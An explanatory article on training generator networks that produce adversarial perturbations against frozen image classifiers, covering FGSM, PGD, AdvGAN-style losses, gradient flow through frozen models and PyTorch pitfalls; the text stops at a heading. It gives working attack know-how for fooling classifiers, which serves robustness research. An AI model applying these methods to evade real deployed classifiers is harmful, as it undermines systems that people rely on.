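# Training adversarial example generators against a frozen target classifier under white-box and black-box threat models

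## What is an adversarial example generator, and what does freezing the target mean?

An adversarial example generator is a neural network that turns ordinary inputs, such as photographs, into inputs that another neural network misclassifies. That other network, the target classifier, is frozen, which means that it has already been trained and its weights (the numbers it learned in training) do not change while the generator trains. Researchers have trained such generators since 2017, mostly against image classifiers, to study where a classifier fails and to produce attacks in bulk.

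### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier f takes an input x, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose f returns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "panda", "gibbon" and "bear". Softmax gives about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier predicts "panda", the class with the highest probability.

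The loss, L(f(x), y), is a number that measures how wrong that output is when the true class is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a panda and 2.41 if it shows a bear.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number it depends on. To train a classifier, developers use backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss. Backpropagation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL. An attacker can use this gradient to change the image in a way that increases the loss, while keeping the weights fixed.

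### Adversarial examples and the budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported that deep networks which do well on ordinary test images also fail on nearly identical copies of them. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, define an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The term has no settled definition, though. Goodfellow (2018), who coined it, prefers a wider sense in which the change need not be small and the input need not even start as a clean image. Work on generators mostly uses the narrower sense, in which an adversarial example is an input, usually only slightly altered, that the classifier gets wrong and a person would not.

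*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example. It starts with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and adds a faint pattern that looks like static. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to a person because no pixel value changed by more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

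Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can have a large effect by considering a linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With weights averaging 0.01 in size and shifts of 0.007, the sum grows by about 10.5, although no single value has changed enough to notice. This calculation is exact only for linear models, but they argue that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

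The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to the input. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the change. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change in any one value, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm measures ordinary straight-line distance, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) allow an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, or sixteen brightness levels out of 255, following what they describe as common practice. That is sixteen times the budget of the panda example, and it may well be visible on a patch of clear sky.

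In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do, so the attacker looks for an input x′, within ε of x, that maximizes L(f(x′), y). In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen wrong class t, and so minimizes L(f(x′), t) instead. This class t is called the target class, while the target classifier is the model under attack. Some papers use a different formulation, in which the attacker searches for the smallest change to x that produces the wrong answer.

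An attack is usually measured by its success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the classifier makes the error the attacker wanted. For untargeted attacks, this rate depends on whether the count includes images the classifier already mislabels. If it does, and the classifier mislabels a quarter of clean images, an attack that changes nothing would have a 25% success rate.

### Attacking one input at a time

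The simplest way to find an adversarial example is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The fast gradient sign method computes the loss gradient once and moves every input value by exactly ε, up where an increase would raise the loss and down where a decrease would. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both this untargeted version and a targeted one, which subtracts the step instead of adding it and computes the loss for the target label t instead of the true label y.

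Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

Each round computes a new gradient at the current point xₖ, and the projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restart the attack from many random points inside the budget, and conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better.

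The single-step method was designed to be fast rather than strong, according to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). PGD is stronger but slower, because every step needs a forward pass through f, from the input to the scores, and a backward pass, from the loss to the pixels. In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, iterative attacks run for 10 steps when untargeted and 300 when targeted, so a targeted attack on its 1,000 images takes 300,000 pairs of passes. Both methods are per-input attacks, which means they repeat the whole calculation for each new image.

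### A network in place of the calculation

A generator moves this work to a training phase. It is a network G with weights θ, and in the commonest form it reads an input and outputs the perturbation to add:

x′ = x + G(x; θ)

Other generators output the whole altered input. In either case, the attacker chooses θ to maximize the average of L(f(x′), y) over a large set of training inputs while keeping the changes small. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimizes the average of L(f(x′), t). PGD solves for a perturbation for one image, whereas all the images share θ, so G has to capture some regularity in how f fails. If it does, that regularity should also hold for images outside the training set. Attacking a new input then takes one forward pass through G, without a gradient, the true label or a run of f.

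*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to classifiers that sort time series, or sequences of measurements, into two classes. The perturbation is ε · tanh(G(x)), where G(x) is the generator's raw output. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so no measurement can shift by more than ε. After training, *GENADA* replaces tanh with the sign function, which shifts every measurement by the full ε. The sign function can't be used during training because it is flat on either side of zero, so it provides no gradient to train the generator.

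Whether a generator saves computation depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to perturb. If training makes 60 passes over 10,000 images, it requires 600,000 forward and backward passes through f, as many as a ten-step attack would use on 60,000 images, before counting the generator's own computation. An attacker with a hundred photographs is therefore better off running PGD, but there is reason to train a generator if photographs keep arriving or each must be perturbed immediately.

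### What is frozen and what is learned

The target f is already fully trained, and its weights stay frozen while the attacker feeds it altered inputs and computes a loss from its outputs. Only the generator's weights θ change, starting at random values and updating at every step. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) contrasts its setup with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns together with a second network that distinguishes the generator's output from real data. *NAG* replaces that second network with the classifier under attack, freezes the classifier's weights, and updates only the generator G.

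A frozen classifier still computes new scores for every altered input, and error signals still travel back through its layers to the generator. But the classifier cannot learn to resist the patterns that G finds, so the generator's objective stays the same throughout training. This also means that G is fitted to one particular version of f. If the owner later retrains the classifier, the attacker has to test whether G's perturbations work on the new version. By the time the attacker uses the generator, θ is fixed too, so neither network is learning.

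Freezing the classifier doesn't determine how much access the attacker has to it. With white-box access, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients through it. With black-box access, the attacker has no weights or gradients and gets only scores, labels or nothing. A frozen model behind a company's web service may be much harder to train against than a frozen model on the attacker's computer.

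### Where the idea came from

The scheme came from work on making photographs look like paintings. In 2015, Leon Gatys and colleagues showed that an image classifier could be used to measure style. Their method runs the new image, the photograph and the painting through a pretrained classifier and compares the activity inside it. It then adjusts the new image's pixels by gradient steps until the image matches the photograph in content and the painting in style. The classifier's weights do not change. The results were striking, but the method was slow. When Johnson, Alahi and Li rebuilt it for comparison in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (2016), a single picture could take up to 500 rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass through a 16-layer network.

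In March 2016 two groups replaced this loop with a trained network. Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Networks*, trained a generator for each style, using the fixed classifier only to compute the loss. Johnson and colleagues did much the same and measured a speed-up of about a thousand times. *Improved Texture Networks* (2017) judged the pictures from both systems worse than those from the slow method, then presented changes that made the fast and slow methods roughly equal in quality.

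In March 2017, *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) applied the idea to attacks. The paper draws the analogy explicitly, with a separately trained network replacing the gradient descent that an attacker would otherwise run on every image. The two setups correspond closely, with the target classifier taking the place of the one that measures style, but their purposes differ. A style network would have failed if it earned a good score through some quirk of the measuring classifier without making the image look like the painting, whereas an attacker wants to exploit such quirks.

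Baluja and Fischer focused on targeted attacks with white-box access. They trained one generator for each wrong class, so they needed ten generators for the ten handwritten digits. They note that a trained generator can be faster than even the single-step FGSM if it is not much larger than the classifier it attacks. A month earlier, Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, had already trained a generator to disguise malware, using a stand-in for the detector they wanted to evade.

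Four more image generators had appeared by January 2018. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, fed their generator random noise instead of an image, so that it produced universal perturbations, single patterns meant to fool the classifier when added to almost any input. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, handled universal and image-specific perturbations in one framework. They rescaled the output to stay within a fixed size limit, whereas Baluja and Fischer had only penalised large changes. Mopuri and colleagues rewarded their generator for turning different random inputs into different universal perturbations. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, arrived at the idea independently of Baluja and Fischer. They kept the target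 frozen but brought back a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered images from real ones, to keep the output realistic.

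## How does the target's error reach the generator if the target never learns?

Backpropagation can compute the loss gradient for both the target's weights and its input. Training the generator needs only the input gradient, and freezing the target's weights doesn't change that gradient.

A very small target shows how the input gradient differs from the weight gradient. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and chooses between two classes. Its margin, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the wrong one, is

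m = 2x₁ − x₂

The target classifies an input correctly when the margin, 2x₁ − x₂, is positive. (The correct class is the same for every input used here.) At the input (1, 0.5), the margin is 1.5. Its gradient with respect to the weights equals the input, (1, 0.5), and a developer still training the classifier would use it to adjust the weights. The attacker discards that gradient and uses the gradient with respect to the input, which equals the weights, (2, −1). Raising x₁ by 0.1 therefore raises the margin by 0.2, and raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1.

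The frozen weights still matter because their values determine which changes to the input will make the classifier less accurate. Baluja and Fischer, who call their generator an ATN, note that although the classifier's weights are frozen, "error derivatives are still passed through them to train the ATN".

### The chain rule for the generator's weights

The attacker wants to know how the loss changes with the generator's weights θ. Those weights affect the loss only by way of the altered input x′ and the target's logits z = f(x′), so the chain rule gives a product:

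∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂θ

The loss gradient, ∂L/∂z, contains, for each class, the rate at which the loss changes with that class's logit. It depends on the attacker's choice of loss and the current logits.

The target's input Jacobian, ∂z/∂x′, is a table with a row for each class and a column for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one pixel. This factor contains the target's weights, which is why the method needs white-box access. An attacker who gets only outputs has to estimate the Jacobian's effect or use another model's Jacobian instead. For the two-input target, whose only output is the margin, the table is (2, −1) at every input. In a deep network it differs from image to image, so the attacker has to run the backward pass through f at every step even though f never changes.

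The generator's Jacobian, ∂x′/∂θ, shows how each pixel of the altered image changes with each generator weight. It includes the effect of any operation that keeps the image valid. If the code clips a pixel at pure white, small changes to θ no longer affect that pixel, and its row of the Jacobian is zero. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe the same problem for per-input attacks, where the search has no gradient to bring a clipped value back once it has gone far past its limit.

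The loss gradient times the input Jacobian is ∂L/∂x′, the gradient whose sign FGSM uses. A per-input attack uses this gradient to change the pixels directly. Generator training also multiplies it by ∂x′/∂θ, which converts the desired pixel changes into changes in the generator's weights θ, and then averages over a batch of images. Opposite changes to the same weight from different images offset each other in that average.

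Software calculates the gradient without building these tables in full, because with 1,000 classes and 150,528 pixel values, the input Jacobian of a single image would have about 150 million entries. PyTorch's *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017) describes the library's differentiation engine as a way of multiplying a vector by a Jacobian. The calculation starts with the 1,000 numbers of the loss gradient and works backwards through the target one operation at a time, until it has one number for each of the 150,528 pixel values. It then continues into the generator in the same way.

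### One training step, in order

1. The attacker draws a batch of images x. If the loss depends on the target's original output, the attacker also runs f on the clean images.
2. The generator produces a raw perturbation for each image. Poursaeed and colleagues multiply it by the smaller of 1 and ε/‖G(x)‖, which shrinks it only if it exceeds the budget, then add it to the image and clip the result to the valid pixel range.
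3. The target computes logits for the altered images, while the software stores the intermediate values it will need for the backward pass.
4. The attacker computes the loss from those logits.
5. The backward pass runs from the loss through every layer of f to the altered image. It multiplies by the target's weights on the way but computes no gradient for them.
6. The backward pass continues through the clipping, the scaling and the generator's layers, and ends with ∂L/∂θ.
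7. The optimiser changes θ by a small step against the gradient, and the attacker clears the stored gradients before the next batch.

Baluja and Fischer say their method took two things from the target: its outputs on the clean images and the error derivatives of steps 5 and 6. They edited the outputs to put the chosen wrong class on top and used the result as the goal for the altered images, so they needed no human labels.

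In another experiment on handwritten digits, the generator also received the activations of one of the target's inner layers as input. Across three generator designs and three settings of the size penalty, the change in success rate ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 6.3 points. Since the extra input didn't consistently improve the success rate, the target's outputs and derivatives seem to have already provided most of the information the generator could use.

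### A two-coordinate example

Suppose the attacker wants to fool the two-input target at (1, 0.5). The generator has two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and adds 0.6·tanh(θ₁) to x₁ and 0.6·tanh(θ₂) to x₂, so neither coordinate can move by more than 0.6. Both weights start at zero, the loss is the margin, and the step size is 1.

At the start, the perturbation is zero and the margin is 1.5. The loss is the margin, so its derivative with respect to the margin is 1. The Jacobian of the margin with respect to the input is (2, −1), and the slope of 0.6·tanh(θ) at zero is 0.6. Multiplying these gives a gradient of (1.2, −0.6) with respect to θ, and subtracting it from θ gives (−1.2, 0.6).

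At the next step, the loss gradient and the input Jacobian are unchanged, but the slope of tanh has fallen to 0.183 for the first coordinate and 0.427 for the second. The resulting gradient is (0.366, −0.427).

| Steps taken | θ | Perturbation | Altered input | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| 1 | (−1.2, 0.6) | (−0.50, 0.32) | (0.50, 0.82) | 0.18 |
| 2 | (−1.57, 1.03) | (−0.55, 0.46) | (0.45, 0.96) | −0.06 |

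After two steps the target misclassifies the input, though its weights are still 2 and −1. The first step moved x₁ further than x₂ because x₁ counts for twice as much in the margin. By the second step x₁ was already close to its limit, so that step mostly moved x₂.

This generator does not use its input, so it has learned a universal perturbation. Adding the same pattern to (1, 1), which was not in the training data, takes the margin from 1.0 to −0.56 and flips that answer too. The pattern generalises easily because the input gradient of a linear target is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient varies with the image, which is a reason to give the generator the image as input.

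The input (1.5, 0.2), however, has a margin of 2.8. Lowering x₁ by the full 0.6 reduces the margin by 1.2, and raising x₂ by 0.6 reduces it by another 0.6, so it can't go below 1.0. The budget therefore contains no adversarial example for this input, and neither longer training nor PGD would help.

### Freezing the weights without cutting the path

In PyTorch, an attacker freezes the target by setting `requires_grad` to False on each of its weights. The altered image still requires a gradient because it came from a generator whose weights do. According to PyTorch's documentation, an operation's output requires a gradient if any of its inputs does, so the gradient can still pass back through the frozen target to the generator. The flag mainly saves computation, since an attacker who forgot it but gave the optimiser only the generator's weights, θ, would still train the same generator.

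It is easy to switch off too much gradient tracking. PyTorch also has a "no-grad" mode and a faster "inference" mode, and according to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, neither records operations for the backward pass, even when an input requires gradients. If the attacker runs the target in either mode at step 3, the logits and the loss are correct, but gradients can't flow from them back to θ. Saving the altered image to a file and reloading it has the same effect.

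If gradients cannot pass through the target and the loss contains only the target's error, the backward pass stops with a message that the loss does not require a gradient. PyTorch's *understanding leaf vs nonleaf tutorial* reproduces this message. Many objectives also penalise large perturbations, and the gradient of that penalty reaches θ without going through the target. Training then runs normally and the loss falls, but the generator learns to change nothing, which an attacker could easily mistake for a sign that the classifier is robust.

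No-grad mode is the right choice for the clean images in step 1, because that step needs no gradients. Inference mode is less safe even there, because PyTorch does not allow its outputs in later calculations that need gradients.

A target with frozen weights can still change. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer using their mean and variance. In training mode, the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch and also updates stored running averages of them. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages without changing them. `requires_grad` has no effect on these averages because they are not weights.

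A PyTorch forum user reported this problem in the thread *Model shows different predictions after training without weight update*. The user froze every parameter of DenseNet-121, an image classifier, then ran it once in training mode with no backward pass. One of its outputs for the same input moved from −0.33 to −0.58. Over thousands of generator steps, the averages would shift toward those of the altered images, and the generator would train against a classifier increasingly different from the one the attacker means to fool. Each image's score would also depend on which other images were in its batch.

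Dropout randomly sets some of a layer's values to zero during training, which makes the target's output vary from one run to the next. The *FAQ* for Foolbox, a library of attacks, lists such randomness as one reason an adversarial example found by the library may fail when the user checks it.

The remedy for both is to put the target in evaluation mode. Despite its name, this mode does not turn gradients off, and so it can't replace freezing. The settings are independent of one another:

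| Setting on the target | Gradients for its weights | Gradient to the generator | Batch normalisation and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | No | Yes | Unaffected |
| Evaluation mode | Yes | Yes | Fixed behaviour |
| No-grad or inference mode | No | No | Unaffected |

An attacker wants to use the settings in the top two rows together. The generator can stay in training mode, but if the code wraps both networks in a single module, putting that module in training mode also puts the target in training mode. A simple check is to save the target's logits for one clean image before training and compare them with its logits for the same image afterwards. The two sets should match up to rounding error.

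### When the target is too confident

Even when gradients can pass through the frozen target to the generator, they can be too small to use. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is the vector of softmax probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class. If the target assigns probability p to the true class, no entry has magnitude greater than 1 − p. In an untargeted attack on a confident classifier, p is close to 1, so backpropagation starts from a very small gradient.

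In the two-coordinate example, a margin of 1.5 corresponds to p = 0.82. If the attacker had maximised cross-entropy instead of minimising the margin, the first gradient would have been 0.18 times as large, and the first step would have reduced the margin to 1.18 instead of 0.18.

Small gradients hurt a generator more than a per-input attack. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until it rounds to zero. A generator averages the gradients of many images before each step, so images with larger gradients have more influence on the update. With two classes, an image with a margin of 8 counts for about 1/540 as much as one with a margin of 1.5. An image that the target already gets wrong, with a margin of −3, counts for about five times as much as the image at 1.5. Plain cross-entropy therefore gives most of the weight to images that the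 target already misclassifies.

When the target is too confident, the generator receives no gradient. Multiplying the example's weights by 100 makes the margin 200x₁ − 100x₂. The target still makes the same decisions, and the perturbation in the table still fools it. But the margin at (1, 0.5) is now 150, and the probability of the wrong class is about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and θ never changes from its starting value. If an attacker trained in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory, this would happen at a margin of about 18.

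Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, has this effect on real networks. The developer trains the classifier with its logits divided by a large constant, then removes the division before deployment. Carlini and Wagner found that with a constant of 100, the summed absolute value of the logits rose from an average of 5.8 to 482, and the gradients mostly rounded to zero. Existing attacks failed, but their own attacks, which use the logits directly, succeeded on every image.

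*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, reproduces the effect on three images of digits. After 200 steps of PGD with the default loss, the distilled classifier's accuracy is still 100%. When the loss is computed on the logits instead and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to zero. Three images are only enough for a demonstration, but the comparison isolates the cause well.

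The replacement is the logit margin loss. For an untargeted attack, the attacker minimises

z_y − max(zᵢ over all i ≠ y)

which is the true class's logit minus its strongest rival's. The gradient of this loss is +1 for the true class, −1 for the rival and 0 for the rest, however confident the target is. The first factor in the chain rule no longer shrinks. In the example with weights 100 times larger, the generator's first gradient becomes (120, −60), and one step flips the answer. That step also overshoots badly, to a part of the tanh curve so flat that learning stops, so the attacker would want a smaller step size.

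Using the logits matters as much as using a margin. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for per-input targeted attacks on digits, including the same margin computed from logits and from softmax probabilities. Against randomly chosen target classes, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded between 44% and 74% of the time, depending on how the attack kept pixels in range. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but needed changes 20 to 27% larger than the logit margin did. They attribute this to cross-entropy's gradient, which they measured at about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The ranking is better supported than this explanation, which fits losses on the raw probability of the target class better than it fits cross-entropy, because cross-entropy's logarithm should cancel most of the effect.

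In a targeted attack that uses cross-entropy, the gradient is large at the start, when the target class has a probability near zero, and fades once the attack has succeeded and that probability nears 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) points out that the logit margin then stops growing, which is a drawback for an attacker who wants a wide margin so that the example will also fool other models.

To deal with saturation, Xiao and colleagues train on the targeted form of the logit margin, with a floor at zero so that an image stops contributing once the chosen class has the highest logit. Poursaeed and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the cross-entropy, which they justify only by its good results. It probably works in an untargeted attack because taking the logarithm divides the gradient by the cross-entropy. When the target is confident, the cross-entropy is almost equal to 1 − p, where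 p is the probability of the correct class, so the division cancels the small factor of 1 − p in the gradient. The logarithm also reduces the influence of images that are already badly misclassified. Against Inception, however, they got the best results from a loss on the logits.

The margin loss's advantage over cross-entropy depends heavily on the target. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 steps of PGD with several losses against 15 defended classifiers of small colour photographs. One defence, neural level sets, kept 79.12% accuracy under cross-entropy but only 40.07% under the logit margin. On 11 others, the margin loss lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.7 points more than cross-entropy did, and on the remaining three it did slightly worse.

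Yu and colleagues suggest that the margin loss is somewhat weaker because it uses only two logits. They keep cross-entropy and divide all the logits by the gap between the top two, multiplied by a factor recomputed at each step. This keeps the gradient well above the rounding error. Their loss beat both of the others on all 15 except neural level sets, where it came within 0.05 points of the margin loss. The same rescaling could be used unchanged in a generator's loss, where it would also even out how much each image contributes to the average, but the experiments cover only per-input attacks.

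## What should the generator be rewarded for, and what does it learn?

If an attacker rewarded the generator only for the label it gets out of the target, the generator could turn every panda into a convincing picture of a gibbon. The target would answer "gibbon" each time, and it would be right. Every design therefore also limits how far the altered image may move from the original, and some add a further reward for realism or variety. Five designs from 2017 and early 2018 differ as follows:

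| Design | Generator's input | Reward for fooling | Limit on the change | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja and Fischer | Image | Match an edited copy of the target's output | Penalty on distance | None |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Image, or one fixed noise pattern | Logarithm of the cross-entropy | Rescaling to the budget | None |
| Xiao and colleagues | Image | Logit margin | Penalty above a set size | Discriminator |
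| Mopuri and colleagues | Random vector | Low probability for the original class | Squashing into the budget | Variety |
| Hayes and Danezis | Random vector | Margin between log-probabilities | Rescaling plus a penalty | None |

### Paying for similarity

Baluja and Fischer minimise a weighted sum of two distances:

β · d(x′, x) + d(f(x′), r(f(x), t))

Here f outputs probabilities and d is an ℓ2 distance. The distance between the images, d(x′, x), keeps the altered image recognisable, and β sets its weight. The other distance compares the target classifier's output on the altered image with the desired output, r(f(x), t), in which the chosen class t ranks first.

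The reranking function r builds that goal from the target's output on the clean image. It sets the probability of class t to 1.5 times the largest probability, leaves the other classes alone, then rescales everything to add up to 1. Suppose the target gives 67% to "panda", 24% to "gibbon" and 9% to "bear", and the attacker wants "bear". The function raises "bear" to about 100%, and rescaling turns 67, 24 and 100 into 35%, 13% and 52%. This puts "bear" first and keeps "panda" above "gibbon".

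A simpler goal would put 100% on "bear". The clean output is more than twice as far from that goal as from the reranked one, so the generator would have to change the image more to reach it. As a side effect, reranking with a multiplier of 1.5 limits the chosen class to at most 60% in the goal, and the loss penalises the generator for making the target classifier any more confident than that.

On handwritten digits the generators mostly kept the order they were trained to keep. When an attack succeeded, the original class stayed in second place between 91.7% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the generator and the value of β. The success rate itself depended heavily on β:

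| Generator for digits | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutions, then a fully connected layer | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutions, then deconvolutions | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Each figure is an average over the ten generators. As β decreased, the success rate rose, but the altered digits looked less and less like the originals. At the largest β, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that their generator could alter so that the classifier labeled it a 1. Because nothing in this design limits the size of the change, a success rate means little without the altered images beside it.

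Another of their experiments shows this trade-off more clearly. They gave 1,000 digits to each of the ten generators separately, and 283 digits fooled the target in all ten versions. When they chained the generators, so that each one altered the previous one's output, 741 digits fooled the target at every step. Each generator faded the original digit a little, which made it easier for the next one to fool the target, and by the ninth step most of the images were unrecognisable. The similarity penalty compared each generator's output only with that generator's input, so the fading accumulated.

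### Adding to the image or redrawing it

A generator can output a perturbation, which the attacker adds to the image, or it can redraw the whole image with the attack built in. Baluja and Fischer tried both against Inception ResNet v2, which classifies photographs into 1,000 classes. Their target classes were binoculars, soccer ball, volcano and zebra.

Baluja and Fischer tested one network design in both versions, which allows a fair comparison. When it redrew the image, it succeeded on 83.0% to 92.1% of 1,000 test photographs, depending on the class. When it output a perturbation, its success rate was 66.0% for binoculars, 56.5% for soccer balls, 43.2% for zebras and 0.2% for volcanoes. A much larger perturbation network did better on three of the classes but got 0.0% on volcanoes. That failure is odd because they had tuned their training settings on the volcano class. Each figure comes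 from a single network trained on about a tenth of the ImageNet training set, so longer training might have closed part of the gap.

The two versions also change the picture differently. The perturbation networks left most of the photograph intact and put large changes in a small region. The redrawing networks blurred fine detail everywhere because they could not reproduce sharp edges. Baluja and Fischer think the networks learned to place the attack around edges, where the similarity penalty would be high anyway and further changes would add little to it. In one photograph of a dog, the network left the sky almost unchanged and added orange dots to the dog's face, and the target classified the result as "volcano".

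### A fixed limit

Poursaeed and colleagues criticise this design for having no fixed bound on the perturbation, which might make it visible. Their own rescaling step enforces the budget ε, so their loss needs no similarity term and no β. It contains only the reward for fooling. For an untargeted attack they minimise

−log H(f(x′), y)

where H is the cross-entropy for the true class y. They also tried choosing the class that the target thinks least likely for the clean image and minimising log H for that class instead. The two losses gave competitive results. In a targeted attack the attacker's chosen class takes the place of the least likely one.

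The table gives the share of 50,000 ImageNet photographs whose predicted label changed, with ε in brightness levels out of 255.

| Target | Per-image, ε = 7 | Per-image, ε = 10 | Per-image, ε = 13 | Universal, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 83.7% |
| VGG-19 | 68.4% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 80.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 85.3% | 98.3% | 99.5% | 82.7% |

This measure, the fooling rate, differs slightly from a success rate because it counts any change of label, including from one wrong label to another. The fooling rates for universal perturbations are 2 to 5 points higher than those of the earlier iterative method, though the earlier Inception figure is for an older version of the network. Under an ℓ2 budget, the iterative method had a higher rate on one of three classifiers, ResNet-152, by 9 points.

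Hayes and Danezis limit the perturbation to a fixed budget and also penalise its norm throughout training. They first scale the perturbation to about a tenth of the budget, then raise the scale whenever the loss stops falling. Their fooling term is the log-probability of the class the target originally predicted minus the highest log-probability among the other classes. This is equivalent to the logit margin, because each log-probability is a logit minus a term shared by all classes, which cancels in the subtraction.

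At ε = 10, Hayes and Danezis's universal perturbations produced error rates of 84.6% on VGG-19, 88.1% on ResNet-152 and 77.1% on Inception-v3. They also compared their results with the figures Mopuri and colleagues had published for the two classifiers both groups attacked. Their error rate was 0.8 points higher on VGG-19 and 9.5 points lower on the first version of Inception. The better objective seems to depend on the target, at least among designs this similar.

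### Does a discriminator help?

Xiao and colleagues call their design AdvGAN. Its loss has three terms:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is the reward for fooling the frozen target. L_hinge is max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which costs nothing until the perturbation's ℓ2 norm exceeds a chosen size c. L_GAN comes from the discriminator D, and in its basic form it is

log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x)))

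averaged over the training images. D outputs the probability that an image is unaltered. It trains to make this expression large, by scoring real images near 1 and altered ones near 0, while the generator trains to make it small. (In practice Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.)

They tested what each term contributes by removing terms and retraining, on handwritten digits with no pixel allowed to change by more than 0.3:

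| Loss | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fooling term plus the plain ℓ2 norm | 86.2% |
| Fooling term plus the hinge | 91.1% |
| Fooling term, hinge and discriminator | 98.3% |

The rise from 86.2% to 91.1% is unsurprising because a plain norm penalty applies to every change, even one well inside the budget, whereas the hinge penalizes only changes that exceed it. The other 7.2 points, which come with the discriminator, are more surprising. The discriminator gives the generator another objective, and at a fixed budget that can't raise the best success rate the generator could reach on its training images. If the discriminator helped, it must have made a good solution easier to find or made it generalize better to new digits. Xiao and colleagues suggest that success may come from the altered images being closer to real ones, but they don't test that explanation. They also report one figure per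 loss and write the two reduced losses without weights, so some of the gain may come from a better balance between the terms.

Poursaeed and colleagues had tried the same idea and dropped it. They report that combining the fooling loss with a discriminative one "led to sub-optimal results" but give no figures.

The two tests differ in almost every other way. Xiao and colleagues altered digits one at a time. Poursaeed and colleagues make their remark about universal perturbations for ImageNet photographs, with a generator that reads a fixed noise pattern and never sees the photograph. A discriminator is probably much harder for such a generator to fool. Every altered image carries the same pattern, so the discriminator only has to learn to spot that pattern, and the generator can't blend it into each picture. A generator that reads a digit can put its changes along the pen strokes, and Xiao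 and colleagues noticed that some of their perturbations highlighted the original digit. The rescaling step also matters because it keeps the change small, which is part of the discriminator's job.

So both findings could be true, and neither shows whether a discriminator helps in general. A fair test would train the same per-image generator on photographs, under a hard budget, several times with and without the discriminator, tuning the weights separately in each case.

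The evidence on realism has a similar gap, because Xiao and colleagues' study included no generator trained without a discriminator. They attacked Inception-v3 on 100 photographs with a budget of only 0.01, aiming each at a random wrong class, and succeeded every time. They then showed 50 online workers pairs of original and altered photographs for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the altered one in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels, and few people would notice a change that small from any attack. The result therefore doesn't show that the discriminator made the photographs realistic.

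### Why some generators ignore the image

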